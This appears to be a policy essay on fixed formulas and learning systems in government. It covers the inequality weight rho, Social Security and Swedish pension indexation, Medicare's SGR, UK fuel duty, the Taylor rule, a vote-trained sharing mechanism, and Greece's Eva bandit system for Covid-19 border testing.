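| 0 | 120 | 110 | A |
| 0.5 | 28.94 | 28.84 | A, narrowly |
| 1 | 7.60 | 7.78 | B |

The ranking changes at a ρ of about 0.54. At that value, an extra pound for someone with an income of 20 counts about 2.4 times as much as one for someone with an income of 100. At a ρ of 1, it counts five times as much. No party campaigns for a particular ρ, but a tax system that used this formula would need one, and choosing it would decide between A and B without anyone voting on either.

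British officials already have such a number. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), which guides the appraisal of government proposals, lets analysts give more weight to benefits for poorer households. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. A pound for a group on half the national median therefore counts as about £2.46. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra income declines as income rises, based on a review of international evidence. It corresponds to ρ, and at 1.3 policy B wins by a wide margin.

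But HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0 for essentially the same quantity, and cites published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Even the gap between 1.0 and 1.3 can change which policy ranks higher. If a policy C gives the two groups 24 and 80, policy A beats C with a ρ of 1.0, but C beats A with a ρ of 1.3. There may be good reasons to use different values for different purposes, but a self-adjusting tax system would have to use one of them, and an official could defend either 1.0 or 1.3 by citing the Treasury.

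In ordinary appraisal the choice of exponent matters less, because it does not determine the decision. HM Treasury requires analysts to show weighted and unweighted results side by side. It warns that no single summary figure is enough to judge value for money, and leaves decision makers to balance the considerations in each case. An automatic update needs a single result, so somebody has to choose between the two beforehand or combine them with a further formula. This removes the case-by-case judgment that the Treasury leaves to decision makers.

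This makes the openness that Mökander and Schroeder hope for harder to achieve. Anyone could read the value of ρ in the law, but few would know what they were agreeing to until they saw how A, B and C ranked under it. Legislators who wanted a real debate could publish a set of such cases with the bill. Even then, a member's preference for B over A would show only that her ρ was above 0.54, not how she would choose between A and C.

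### Putting the goal into law

Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, consider what happens when a legislature writes a learning system into the law itself. In one of their examples, a pollution standard for factories contains a reinforcement-learning algorithm that resets the emission limit as companies and their customers change their behaviour.

In their view, such a law moves human judgment to the design stage, where the public is less likely to see it. The kind of judgment also changes. An official who decides where to resettle a refugee family knows something about that family, whereas the engineers who design a resettlement algorithm are not considering any particular family and may know very little about being a refugee. Their blind spots become part of the law, and the people affected may not realise that anyone made a judgment.

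Even so, Cuéllar and Huq think the move can be worthwhile. Like Mökander and Schroeder, they see a written goal as a chance to show the public what an agency wants and which trade-offs it makes. The same judgment may therefore become easier to see for people who read the design documents, but harder for a factory owner who receives only the new limit.

Legislatures gain flexibility. They pass laws only occasionally, and the text is fixed once enacted, while a learning system could respond to migration patterns or kinds of fraud that nobody foresaw. Legislatures would also depend less on agencies, which may be slow or too close to the industries they regulate, but more on programmers, whom an industry could also influence.

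The harder problem is that later legislatures have less influence. At present, a new majority in the US Congress can change how an agency applies an old law by adjusting the agency's budget or putting pressure on its leaders, but these methods have less effect if the law contains its own procedure for adapting. Cuéllar and Huq see a democratic argument for this, because voters pay most attention when a law is passed and could hold their representatives responsible for a decision that mattered. But they warn that a coalition could go on governing through "the dead hand of the past" long after it had lost its support.

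Suppose one majority enacts a tax system with a ρ of 1, then loses an election to parties that would have chosen 0.5. As the economy changes, the system keeps finding new policies that resemble B. The new majority can amend the law like any other, but this takes a vote in both chambers, whereas talking to the head of an agency might once have been enough. A law that adapts successfully, like an indexed minimum wage, also gives its opponents fewer occasions to reopen it, unless it has a sunset clause, which makes it lapse on a set date if it isn't renewed.

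### Letting people vote on the results

If people find it hard to state their values in a formula, a system might learn from their votes instead. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this with an investment game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player always gets 10, and in the most unequal version the other three get 2 each. Everyone decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent before the players get it back. The question is how to divide it. If the rich player puts in 5 coins and the others put in all they have, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers used three familiar ways of sharing it:

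- **Equal shares** give every player 4.4 coins.
- **Returns in proportion to coins contributed** give the rich player 8 and the others 3.2 each.
- **Returns in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed** give the rich player 2.5 and the others 5 each.

Each method has a weakness. Equal shares tempt people to keep their own coins and benefit from what others contribute. The second method preserves the initial inequality. Under the third, the rich player gets back less than she put in, and in unequal groups rich players were slow to contribute.

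The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier games. A learning system then searched for the sharing method that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New human players tried the learned method and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to use in a last set of rounds, with real money at stake. They did not know who had designed either method.

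| Rival method | Votes for the learned method |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| Learned from simulated players who only maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They did too little to reward poorer players who gave generously. The learned method's closest contest was with the third method. In the most unequal groups, the learned method got 47.4 percent of the vote against it, which was not reliably different from an even split.

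The winning method paid players mainly by the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. This helped poorer players and penalized free riders harshly. The system trained on purely self-interested players paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who were a majority. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off, and the method lost the vote.

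Voting this way avoids part of the difficulty of writing a goal, because nobody has to choose a ρ or subscribe to a theory of justice. The players judged two methods after trying both, much as Lindblom's administrator learns what she values by comparing actual policies. The result was also not in any of the standard theories.

But the researchers still had to write a goal. Their simulated players voted according to how much they received relative to the coins they started with, because this had best predicted how real players voted in pilot games. A player who cared about how her neighbour was doing would have influenced the system only indirectly, through her play. Koster and colleagues also chose majority rule, which they acknowledge could let a majority override a minority. They suggest changing the objective to protect minorities, as laws do, but this change would bring back the problem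 of stating values in advance.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review with several of the same authors, adds that learning from votes provides only a limited version of democracy, which leaves out deliberation, institutions and political leadership. A vote shows which method someone preferred, but not whether she thought it was fair or just earned more under it. People who know that a system is learning from them may also behave strategically to influence it.

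The same review describes a version with repeated voting. Researchers started with a random method of sharing, let people play and vote, retrained the system on the results and repeated the process with new players. After about seven cycles, the system had produced a method more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. This comes closer to continuing consent, but each cycle had different voters, and a game lasts less than an hour. Residents of a city cannot compare two tax systems that quickly, and some effects of a tax, such as where firms choose to build, take years to appear. Koster and colleagues see their method as a way to develop proposals that elected representatives would decide whether to carry out, and do not recommend government by AI.

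### What the goal leaves out

Anything missing from an objective function has a weight of zero. Suppose the tax system with a ρ of 1 has chosen policy B, and then finds a variant that gives the two groups 30.1 and 80 but requires every household to report each purchase. The formula ranks the variant higher, no matter how much people would hate it. An official would probably have noticed the problem, even if privacy had never come up when the legislature discussed inequality. Something similar happened in the AI Economist's simulations, where a goal that combined productivity and equality led to tax rates of up to 80 percent on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues think this result is unlikely to be politically acceptable.

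Designers can respond by adding privacy to the goal, but then they have to say how much income a household should give up for it. They can instead write a constraint, which suits value rationality better because it does not trade a duty against income. Constraints are crude, though. Under a limit of ten reported purchases a month, the tenth counts as harmless and the eleventh as intolerable. Designers can also deny the system any control over reporting requirements. This is the most reliable protection, since nobody has to foresee every way the system might misuse that control, but it gives up part of the division of labour by returning the decision to people.

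The first two remedies work only for values that somebody thought of. A complete goal would rank every policy the system might try as people would on reflection, including policies nobody has imagined. Governments would want a learning system largely because it can find such policies, but these are the policies for which its goal is least reliable. Gaps in the goal become more serious as the system gets more levers and more freedom to experiment.

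Even a goal that satisfied everyone today could lose support. US guidance on regulatory analysis briefly included income weights similar to the British ones, until a new administration revoked the guidance. The economist Viscusi, a critic of the weights, thinks a centrist Democratic administration would probably have done the same. Analysts can drop a weight as soon as the guidance changes, but a weight written into a self-adjusting tax would stay in force until the legislature amended the law.

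The system could perhaps re-estimate ρ from new data, such as surveys and studies of behaviour. These may show how much difference an extra pound makes to people at various incomes, but they cannot show how far a government should favour the poor over, say, people who have worked longer hours for their money. A system that revised ρ would also revise the standard by which the public judged its performance.

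Cuéllar and Huq expect that adaptive laws may drift from their purpose, either because of a mistake in the reward function or because someone has deliberately manipulated the system. They propose "tripwires" against abuses such as capture by private interests, and say that the people affected must be able to argue in ordinary language about whether the system is doing its job. They also recognise that correcting the drift may require the same experts, officials and interest groups that the system was supposed to make unnecessary. In the tax example, legislators would have to look at the rates the system had set and decide whether these were what they had meant by equality.

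## Fixed formulas and the governments that overrode them

Denmark began raising pensions in line with prices in 1933, and most other rich countries did something similar over the following decades, according to De Tavernier and Boulhol's OECD review of automatic pension rules. Legislatures have therefore used fixed formulas for far longer than learning systems, and have had many chances to reject what a formula produced. The conditions for human control were also unusually good, because the formulas were public and a legislature could change any of them by an ordinary vote.

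### Social Security and the benefits that rose twice

Before 1975, benefits under Social Security, the US public pension, rose only when Congress passed a special act, according to the Social Security Administration's *Prior Cost-of-Living Adjustments*. Members of Congress benefited from this arrangement. The programme's actuaries assumed that wages would not grow, so wage growth brought in more money than they had planned for. Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund Part II* (2023) describes how Congress periodically used the surplus to raise benefits, while critics complained that inflation hurt retirees while they waited for an increase.

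Congress raised benefits by 15 percent in 1970, 10 percent in 1971 and 20 percent in 1972. Together these come to 52 percent, far more than the rise in prices. The law with the third increase, which President Nixon signed on 1 July 1972, also introduced automatic adjustments from 1975:

new benefit = old benefit × (1 + rise in consumer prices)

At first the adjustment applied only if prices had risen by at least 3 percent, according to EBSCO's *Social Security Amendments of 1972*. Benefits did not go down if prices fell.

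Congress indexed pensions even though voting to raise them is popular. The American political scientist R. Kent Weaver tried to explain why in *Automatic Government* (1988), which compares programmes that Congress had indexed with others, such as the minimum wage, that it had not. He argued that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain. A yearly decision on pensions wins credit when there is money to give away. When money is short, members have to disappoint either pensioners or taxpayers in a public vote, which indexation lets them avoid. The other motive was to control spending. Many conservatives supported indexation in 1972 because they expected it to cost less than letting Congress set the increases.

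The 1972 law turned out to be much more expensive than that because it mistakenly adjusted future retirees' pensions for inflation twice. In simplified form, a new pension was a percentage of the worker's average past wage. If the percentage is 40 and the average wage is $500 a month, the pension is $200. If prices rise by 10 percent, the pension should rise to $220, and the law achieved this by raising the percentage from 40 to 44. But it also raised the percentage for future retirees, whose wages were already rising with inflation. A younger worker whose average wage has risen to $550 gets 44 percent of that, or $242, which is 21 percent more than $200, although prices have risen by only 10 percent.

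The real formula applied lower percentages to higher earnings, which offset much of the error as long as wages grew much faster than prices. High inflation in the 1970s ended this offset. With inflation at 5 percent a year, the percentage in the example would pass 100 after nineteen years, and new retirees would get more than their average wage.

The Social Security Administration's *Consultant Panel on Social Security (1976)* reports that policymakers soon realised they would have to revisit the law. The panel of outside experts recommended tying new pensions to prices. Congress instead tied them to wages in 1977, and kept the link to prices for people who had already retired. Under the panel's method, each generation of retirees would have fallen further behind the workers of its day. Congress's method prevented this but cost more. To correct a technical mistake, Congress had to decide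 how well off retirees should be compared with workers.

The correction gave people born from 1917 onwards lower benefits than slightly older neighbours with similar careers, a gap known as the "notch". They campaigned about it for years, and Congress eventually set up a commission. Kelley and Humphreys, two former congressional staff members, wrote *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue*, a history of the 1977 law, for the commission. In 1994 the commission recommended against any compensation.

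Officials expected the 1977 law to keep Social Security's income above its spending from 1980 into the next century. It did not, and in 1983 Congress delayed that year's benefit increase by six months as part of a larger plan to rescue the programme's finances. Otherwise, Congress has mostly let the annual adjustment take effect.

### The formula for doctors' fees

Congress had much more trouble with the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR), a formula for paying doctors that it adopted in 1997 for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare already had a fee schedule, but fixing the price of a scan does not limit the number of scans. Hahn and Mulvey (2012), in *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*, trace the formula to a concern that the schedule alone would not hold down total spending on doctors.

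The SGR set a target for that total, which grew roughly in line with the economy. If doctors' services cost more than the target, everyone's fees were to rise more slowly or fall. In simplified form:

adjustment = 0.75 × (last year's target − last year's spending) ÷ last year's spending
+ 0.33 × (all targets so far − all spending so far) ÷ last year's spending

The adjustment could not go below −7 percent or above +3 percent, and officials combined it with the rise in doctors' costs. The second line of the formula carried forward the gap between spending and the target from earlier years. Suppose the target is $100 billion a year and doctors' services cost $105 billion. After one year the adjustment is −5.1 percent. If nothing changes, by the fourth year the excess totals $20 billion, and the formula gives −9.9 percent, which the limit reduces to −7. An individual doctor could do almost nothing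 about this, because a doctor who ordered fewer scans took the same cut as everyone else.

Medicare physician fees fell by about 5 percent in 2002. Congress prevented or quickly reversed every later cut, often for only a few months. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (2014) lists a December 2013 law that raised fees by 0.5 percent for three months and another, signed on 1 April 2014, that held them level for another year. Relias Media's *Congress Repeals Sustainable Growth Rate* counts 17 temporary measures, which cost $150 billion.

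Under many of these laws, officials had to calculate the next fee as if the override had never happened, so the postponed cuts accumulated. By the spring of 2015, doctors faced a 21.2 percent cut. The Senate voted 92 to 8 to repeal the formula (Backer, *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts*, 2015). Congress replaced it with yearly updates set in law (MedPAC, *Review of CMS's letter concerning the 2016 fee schedule for physicians*, 2015). These updates did not adjust for inflation, and a few years later Congress was passing temporary increases again.

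The SGR still had an effect while Congress was overriding it. Medicare calculates each fee by multiplying the points assigned to a service by a dollar amount. That amount was $31.001 in 1992, according to *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*, published by the AMA, the main association of US doctors. It fell slightly from about $36.79 in 2003 to $35.82 in 2014, while nearly all other prices rose. Doctors counted a freeze as a victory when the alternative was a 20 percent cut, so the formula may have saved Medicare a good deal of money even though no one was willing to apply it.

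### Sweden's brake

Sweden went further than the United States and tried to build a pension system that would stay solvent without new decisions. Its main public pension rises every January with average wages, minus 1.6 percentage points. In return for the deduction, people start retirement on a higher pension. Settergren (2019), in *Comments on automatic balancing mechanism in Swedish earnings related pension system*, points out the weakness of this arrangement, which is that it can run into deficit if the number of workers falls. Ole Settergren helped to design the remedy, which parliament adopted in 2001. Each year officials calculate

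balance ratio = (estimated value of future contributions + buffer funds) ÷ pensions owed

When the ratio falls below 1, the pension index is multiplied by it. If wages rise by 3 percent, for example, pensions normally rise by about 1.4 percent, but with a ratio of 0.98 they fall by about 0.6 percent. Once the system recovers, pensions rise faster than usual until they have caught up. Settergren describes the mechanism as an attempt to manage a conflict between financial stability and "social stability". The pensions agency, Pensionsmyndigheten, publishes a balance sheet and a mathematical description of the ratio in its *Orange Report*, so anyone can follow the calculation.

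The ratio stayed close to 1 until 2007. Then share prices collapsed, the buffer funds lost 21.3 percent in 2008, and the ratio fell below 1 for the first time, as the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2009) reported. Because the figures take effect after a delay, the cut was due in 2010, an election year.

Parliament changed the calculation before that happened. Officials would use the average value of the buffer funds over three years, two of them good, instead of the value at the end of the year. That raised the ratio for 2008 from about 0.967 to 0.983, and the brake cut pensions by 1.7 percent instead of 3.3. Wage growth was also low, so pensions fell by 3.0 percent in 2010, and they fell by another 4.3 percent in 2011. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2011) noted that a slower adjustment at the start meant more adjustment later. The government also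 reduced pensioners' taxes.

Using an average has a good technical justification, because share prices on one day in December are a poor guide to whether a pension system can pay its debts over forty years. That was equally true in 2001, but parliament adopted an average only when a cut was coming.

The brake also treats generations differently. The 2011 analysis from Boston College uses the example of a worker whose pension account earns 4 percent a year for two years while the brake is on, then 6 percent a year for two years during the catch-up. If the normal rate is 5 percent, money that was in the account from the start grows to almost the same amount as it would have without the brake. But 100 kronor paid in just before the catch-up grows to 112.4 kronor instead of 110.3, because it earns the higher rate without having earned the lower one. Retirees pay nothing in, so they cannot gain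 this way, and some of them die before their pensions recover.

Sweden has since added a rule for sharing surpluses. When the balance ratio goes above 1.15, part of the surplus will go to the people in the system. IPE, a magazine about pensions, reports that the legislation follows an August 2025 agreement in the cross-party group responsible for the system.

### How many countries do this, and how many stop

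According to De Tavernier and Boulhol, about two-thirds of OECD countries have a rule that automatically adjusts pensions to an ageing population or to the state of pension finances, not counting ordinary indexation to prices or wages. Seven countries link the retirement age or other retirement conditions to life expectancy, six adjust benefits to changes in life expectancy, the wage bill or the balance between workers and pensioners, and seven have a balancing mechanism. A country can appear in more than one group.

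Most of the rules take effect without a vote, but in some countries parliament has to confirm each change. In Canada, politicians get the first chance to close a deficit, and the automatic adjustment applies only if they cannot agree on another solution.

Several governments have introduced such rules and then suspended or abolished them. In 2013, Spain adopted a rule that allowed pensions to rise by only 0.25 percent a year while the system was in deficit. Pensioners held large protests in 2018, and Spain went back to raising pensions in line with prices. De Tavernier and Boulhol list it among the countries without a mechanism. Italy kept its link between life expectancy and the retirement age, but let more people retire early. The OECD says that governments "sometimes" suspended or eliminated their rules to avoid benefit cuts and later retirement. It is hard to give a precise rate because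 it is unclear whether Italy should count.

Governments remain interested in automatic adjustment. OECD's *Recent pension reforms*, which covers the two years to September 2025, reports that the Slovak Republic has linked early retirement to life expectancy. The report also recommends tying pensions to total contributions, as Estonia largely does, because forecasters have repeatedly overestimated how many children people will have. In 1994 they expected 2.01 births per woman in the OECD by 2025, and the latest estimate is 1.46. Tying pensions to total contributions does not require a correct forecast, because pensions then adjust to what workers actually pay in.

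### The fuel duty that never rises

UK governments have overridden the rule for raising fuel duty for fifteen years without abolishing it. Fuel duty is a tax on each litre of petrol or diesel, and official policy is to raise it every year in line with the retail prices index (RPI), a measure of inflation. Until 2011, the plan was to add an extra penny a year. The aim was to preserve the tax's real value, and for a time to increase it. Fuel duty still raises £24 billion a year.

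*Fuel duties*, by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, records that the government postponed the rise due in April 2011 to January 2012, then August 2012, then January 2013, and finally cancelled it. Chancellors cancelled later rises at almost every opportunity, and in 2022 they added a "temporary" 5p cut, which took the main rate from 57.95p to 52.95p a litre.

In November 2025 the government again promised to end the cut, in three steps between September 2026 and March 2027, followed by annual increases. Then war in the Middle East pushed up fuel prices. In May 2026 ministers put off the first step until January (*Amended Fuel Duty rates*, 2026). On 28 October the chancellor, John Healey, extended the cut for another six months and deferred the rise with inflation to 1 July 2027 (HM Treasury, *Budget 2026*, 2026). Raising the tax would have been hard with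 diesel close to a record £2 a litre, but governments had found reasons not to raise it over the previous fourteen years too. Lyon (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counts this as the fifteenth consecutive year of the freeze.

Environmental campaigners and hauliers disagree about the freeze. Green Alliance's *Budget briefing 2025* (2025) estimates that it has made UK carbon dioxide emissions as much as 5 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and that increases in line with inflation could raise around £5 billion a year. The head of the Road Haulage Association called the planned rises "a hammer blow for many businesses", in a statement carried by Transport News' *Budget* (2025). According to HM Treasury, the government's decisions since the last election save the average car driver £230 and the average heavy goods driver nearly £4,000, about seventeen times as much, which gives hauliers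 much more reason than other drivers to organise.

The rule survives partly because it makes the public finances look better. Parliament requires the OBR to base its forecasts on stated policy, so each forecast includes future duty rises that few people expect. In November 2025 the OBR warned that revenue would be £3.6 billion a year lower than forecast between 2027-28 and 2030-31 if the duty stayed where it was. Abolishing the rule would mean admitting to that gap. US budget forecasts had a similar problem because they included SGR cuts to doctors' fees that Congress was never going to allow.

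### A formula that only advises

Central banks use formulas in a different way. In *Discretion versus policy rules in practice* (1993), the American economist John Taylor showed that a short equation came close to the interest rates that the US Federal Reserve had recently been setting:

interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

All the numbers are percentages. The output gap is the difference between the economy's output and its normal level, the first 2 is the inflation target, and the last 2 is a normal interest rate after subtracting inflation. When inflation is 2 percent and output is normal, the rate is 4 percent. If inflation rises to 4 percent and output is 1 percent above normal, the rate is 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 7.5 percent. Each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the interest rate, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after subtracting inflation.

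The Taylor rule could easily run automatically, but Taylor advised against following it mechanically. He wanted the Federal Reserve's committee to consult it alongside other information and use judgment. His example was the stock market crash of October 1987, when the Federal Reserve supplied banks with extra money to prevent a panic. Neither inflation nor output had changed yet, so the rule would have given no reason to act.

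The freedom to depart from the rule has drawbacks as well. In early 2022, US inflation was about 6 percent. At that level the rule gives an interest rate of 10 percent even when output is normal, but the Federal Reserve's rate was still close to zero. Few economists wanted 10 percent, but many thought the committee had waited too long to raise rates. Taylor had earlier supported a bill requiring the Federal Reserve to publish a rule and explain any departure from it. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2015, but it never became law.

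An advisory formula would suit an interest rate better than a pension. The committee that sets the rate meets eight times a year to make that one decision, and its members are specialists who do not face election. The politicians Weaver describes wanted a formula so that they would not have to decide, and an advisory one would still have left the decision to them.

### When governments step in

In most of these cases, governments stepped in when people could see a loss coming and had an organisation to speak for them. Doctors knew months ahead how much their fees would fall on 1 April 2015. Social Security's annual adjustment, which can only raise benefits or leave them unchanged, has run for half a century with little interference. De Tavernier and Boulhol similarly expect governments to overturn a pension rule that makes up for neglected finances if it reduces people's pensions or raises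 the retirement age too quickly, and they recommend mechanisms that avoid harsh adjustments.

The visibility of a loss seems to matter more than its size. With inflation at 4 percent, the yearly rise in fuel duty would be a little over 2p on a litre of petrol that cost 173.5p in October 2026. But ministers have to announce the rise in the Budget, and petrol stations display their prices in large figures by the road. The British income tax allowance, the amount people can earn before paying income tax, is much less conspicuous. By law it rises with prices unless parliament decides otherwise, but parliament has kept it at £12,570 since 2021. Someone whose pay only keeps up with inflation therefore pays tax on a growing share of it. The government overrode this formula to raise money, and the people who lost out were numerous, unorganised and often unaware of the loss.

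Sweden fits the pattern less well. Pensioners there are numerous and could see the cuts of 2010 and 2011 on their payslips, yet parliament softened the first cut but let both go ahead. The most likely reason is that the main parties had designed the system together, so none of them could campaign against it without criticizing its own work. De Tavernier and Boulhol also stress that wide political agreement is important when a country introduces such a rule.

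The legal default also matters. In later work that De Tavernier and Boulhol draw on, Weaver and Barry Bosworth argue that an automatic rule makes it harder for politicians to neglect a pension system's finances. Under such a rule, a cut happens without anyone having to propose it, and opponents have to defend the cost of stopping it. That describes Sweden, but not the inflation-linked rise in British fuel duty. The duty is set in pence in a 1979 act, and inflation erodes its value, a form of policy drift, until the government puts a higher number into law. A chancellor can therefore avoid the increase by not legislating for it. The 5p cut, by contrast, ends unless ministers extend it. That default makes an override more awkward, but not enough to prevent one when drivers are angry, and ministers have extended the cut every time.

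These cases probably exaggerate how often people step in, because researchers and journalists write about formulas that cause trouble and rarely about, for example, a licence fee that has risen with prices for thirty years without complaint. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether people left a formula alone because they approved of its results or because they had forgotten about it.

Every group that fought a formula had a specific figure and date to contest. Drivers on a road where the toll changes every five minutes have neither, so they could organise only against the whole formula or its cap.

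### Whose values the overrides served

An override gives the decision back to people, but they may use it to protect whoever is complaining. To weigh values, they would also have to consider people who are absent from the discussion.

The 1977 repair of Social Security comes closest to a deliberate choice. Congress had expert advice and two workable methods that would affect retirees and workers differently, and it could explain why it chose the more generous one. It also accepted that a vocal group would lose. But Congress had this discussion because the formula was about to become unaffordable. If the error had cost only a little each year, Congress might not have discussed how pensions should compare with wages.

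The SGR produced many more votes and less discussion of purposes. With a cut due in weeks, Congress mostly asked how to get to the next deadline and had little time to ask what Medicare should pay doctors for. Members did weigh doctors' fees against some other spending, because they usually looked for savings to cover the cost, often in payments to hospitals and other providers. After twelve years of temporary measures, the 2015 repeal dealt with the larger question of what Medicare should pay for, and tied part of doctors' pay to measures of quality.

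In Sweden the conflict was between current pensioners, who wanted a smaller cut, and everyone who would depend on the system later. Parliament could have debated how much to ask of each group. Instead, it reduced the cut by changing how officials valued the buffer funds, which few voters would recognise as a choice between generations. The decision may well have been fair, since pensioners could not go back and save more, but the method made its fairness difficult to debate.

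Governments have overridden the fuel duty formula most often, and possibly with the least deliberation. The chancellor announces a decision in parliament every year, newspapers report it, and interest groups on both sides respond. Nominally, this is the regular occasion for debate that critics of automation want to keep. But each government decided about a single year, in which the cost looked modest and drivers were certain to notice. Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) quotes the OBR's estimate that freezes from 2010-11 to 2026-27 will have cost £120 billion, a sum no government ever proposed spending on cheaper fuel. The May 2026 tax note on the latest delay has one sentence on carbon emissions, which says the measure will "likely maintain any marginal impact". The row for the cost to the public finances is blank, to be filled in later.

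## Systems that learn the policy from its results

With a learning system, people write down a goal, a set of options and a method of learning. The results of earlier choices then determine which option the system uses, for whom and how often. Doctors could calculate their Medicare fee cuts months ahead, but nobody can do the same for a learning system's choices. Next year's pension increase under indexation also depends on something unknown, the inflation rate, but the law already fixes the increase for every possible rate.

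### Dividing applicants between two programmes

Bandit algorithms are among the simplest learning systems. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide her coins between trying each machine (exploration) and playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation). Public agencies have a similar problem, as Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Ads*. An environmental regulator can keep inspecting known polluters, or use some inspections to check factories it knows little about.

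Suppose an employment office offers workshops and internships, and has sent 40 people to each. Of these, 12 workshop participants and 18 interns found jobs. Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that dates from 1933, would divide the next applicants like this:

1. **Start without an opinion.** Before any results come in, the software treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for each programme. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.
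2. **Take in the results.** After 12 successes and 28 failures, the most plausible success rate for workshops is 30 percent, and rates further away are less and less likely. The exact curve is a Beta distribution with parameters 13 and 29, each one more than the count. Internships have a Beta distribution with parameters 19 and 23, which peaks at 45 percent.
3. **Draw.** When an applicant arrives, the software draws one success rate at random from each curve, say 33 percent for workshops and 41 percent for internships.
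4. **Assign.** The applicant goes to the programme with the higher draw, in this case an internship.
5. **Record.** Once the office knows whether she found a job, the software adds her result to the counts and goes back to step 2.

The curves overlap, so workshops sometimes get the higher draw. Given the results so far, the probability that internships are the better programme is about 92 percent. Internships get the higher draw with the same probability, so about 92 of the next 100 applicants go to them. The office used to split applicants evenly, and that changed without any official deciding to change it.

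If 41 of those 92 interns and 2 of the 8 workshop participants find jobs, the probability and the share of applicants who go to internships both rise to about 97 percent. Nobody could have known that figure beforehand, because it depends on how the applicants fared.

The method's appeal is that it can get more people into work. At success rates of 30 and 45 percent, an even split gets 37 or 38 out of 100 people into work, and a split of 8 to 92 gets about 44. But once only three applicants in a hundred go to workshops, the office learns very little about them. If the first 40 participants were unlucky, or if employers start to value the workshops more, the office could take years to find out.

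Officials still chose the two programmes and decided that finding a job counts as success, so a week of night shifts scores the same as a permanent post.

### Border testing in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only about a sixth of arriving households for Covid-19. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how Eva worked, using a bandit algorithm at its core.

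Travellers filled in a form at least a day before arrival, giving their country, region, age group and gender. Every day the software used the last two weeks of test results to estimate the infection rate in each group of travellers. It then gave each group a score that rose with the estimated rate and its uncertainty. High-scoring groups got most of the tests, and the results came back within 48 hours to update the estimates. The policy parameter, the share of each group to test, changed daily without anyone's approval.

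Eva's designers estimate that in August and September it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing, Greece's original plan, would have found. They put the ratio at 1.36 in October, when there were fewer travellers and so enough tests for 31 percent of them instead of 18 percent. Choosing whom to test makes less difference when a larger share of travellers is tested.

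The comparison with fixed formulas is more relevant to the choice between the two kinds of update rule. A government could have used an easily explained formula that tested travellers in proportion to the reported cases, deaths or positive test rates in their home countries. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as those formulas would have in the peak season, and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October. When Bastani and colleagues used the public figures to predict which countries' travellers were high-risk, the predictions were barely better than chance, so a formula based on those figures would have sent many tests to the wrong people. Reported cases also typically lagged about nine days behind infections among travellers.

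Eva's developers produced these estimates. To work out what other methods would have found, they gave more weight to results from travellers whom Eva was unlikely to test. The figures cover infections found at the border and don't measure how many people in Greece avoided falling ill as a result.

### What Greek officials kept for themselves

Public health officials set the number of tests available at each point of entry, and a committee of experts decided that laboratories could pool samples in groups of five. Officials also kept the power to "grey-list" a country, which meant requiring its travellers to bring a negative test result. Grey-listing was a much bigger step than testing more people at the airport, because it cut travel from a country by about 39 percent.

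Eva only identified candidates for grey-listing. An estimated infection rate above 0.5 percent usually led to a discussion with the government's Covid-19 taskforce, and the prime minister's office reviewed and authorised the decision. Greece grey-listed ten countries that summer. The designers could have automated the grey-listing decision too, with a threshold that balanced infections against lost visitors, but they found it hard to get one from the officials, who wanted to be free to consider other factors.

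The same thing happened when the team planned which laboratories would serve which ports. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that policymakers were "reluctant or unable" to put a price on finding another infection. So the team showed them several possible networks, with 31 to 43 routes, and the number of infections each would probably catch. Officials could then choose a network without stating what finding another infection was worth in euros. This is good evidence for Lindblom's view that people weigh values by comparing actual policies, especially because the officials had good reason to give the designers a number if they had one.

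Leaving grey-listing to people also affected the design of the software, because they had to be able to make sense of its estimates. For each group of travellers, Eva used a weighted average:

estimated rate = (S × average rate of all groups + n × group's own rate) ÷ (S + n)

Here n is the number of people tested from the group in the last two weeks, and S sets how much evidence it takes to move the estimate away from the average. Suppose S is 300 and the average rate is 0.2 percent. If 1 of 100 travellers from a small country tests positive, the estimate is 0.4 percent, below the level that usually started a discussion. If 27 of 2,700 travellers from a large country test positive, the same proportion, the estimate is 0.92 percent.

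The designers also tried a more complex machine-learning method on the same data. With this method, adding one positive test from one country cut the estimate for another, apparently unrelated country by 81 percent and raised the estimate for a third by 504 percent. The estimate that fell had been above 3 percent, high enough to justify talks about travel restrictions. An official who saw it drop overnight could not have found out why.

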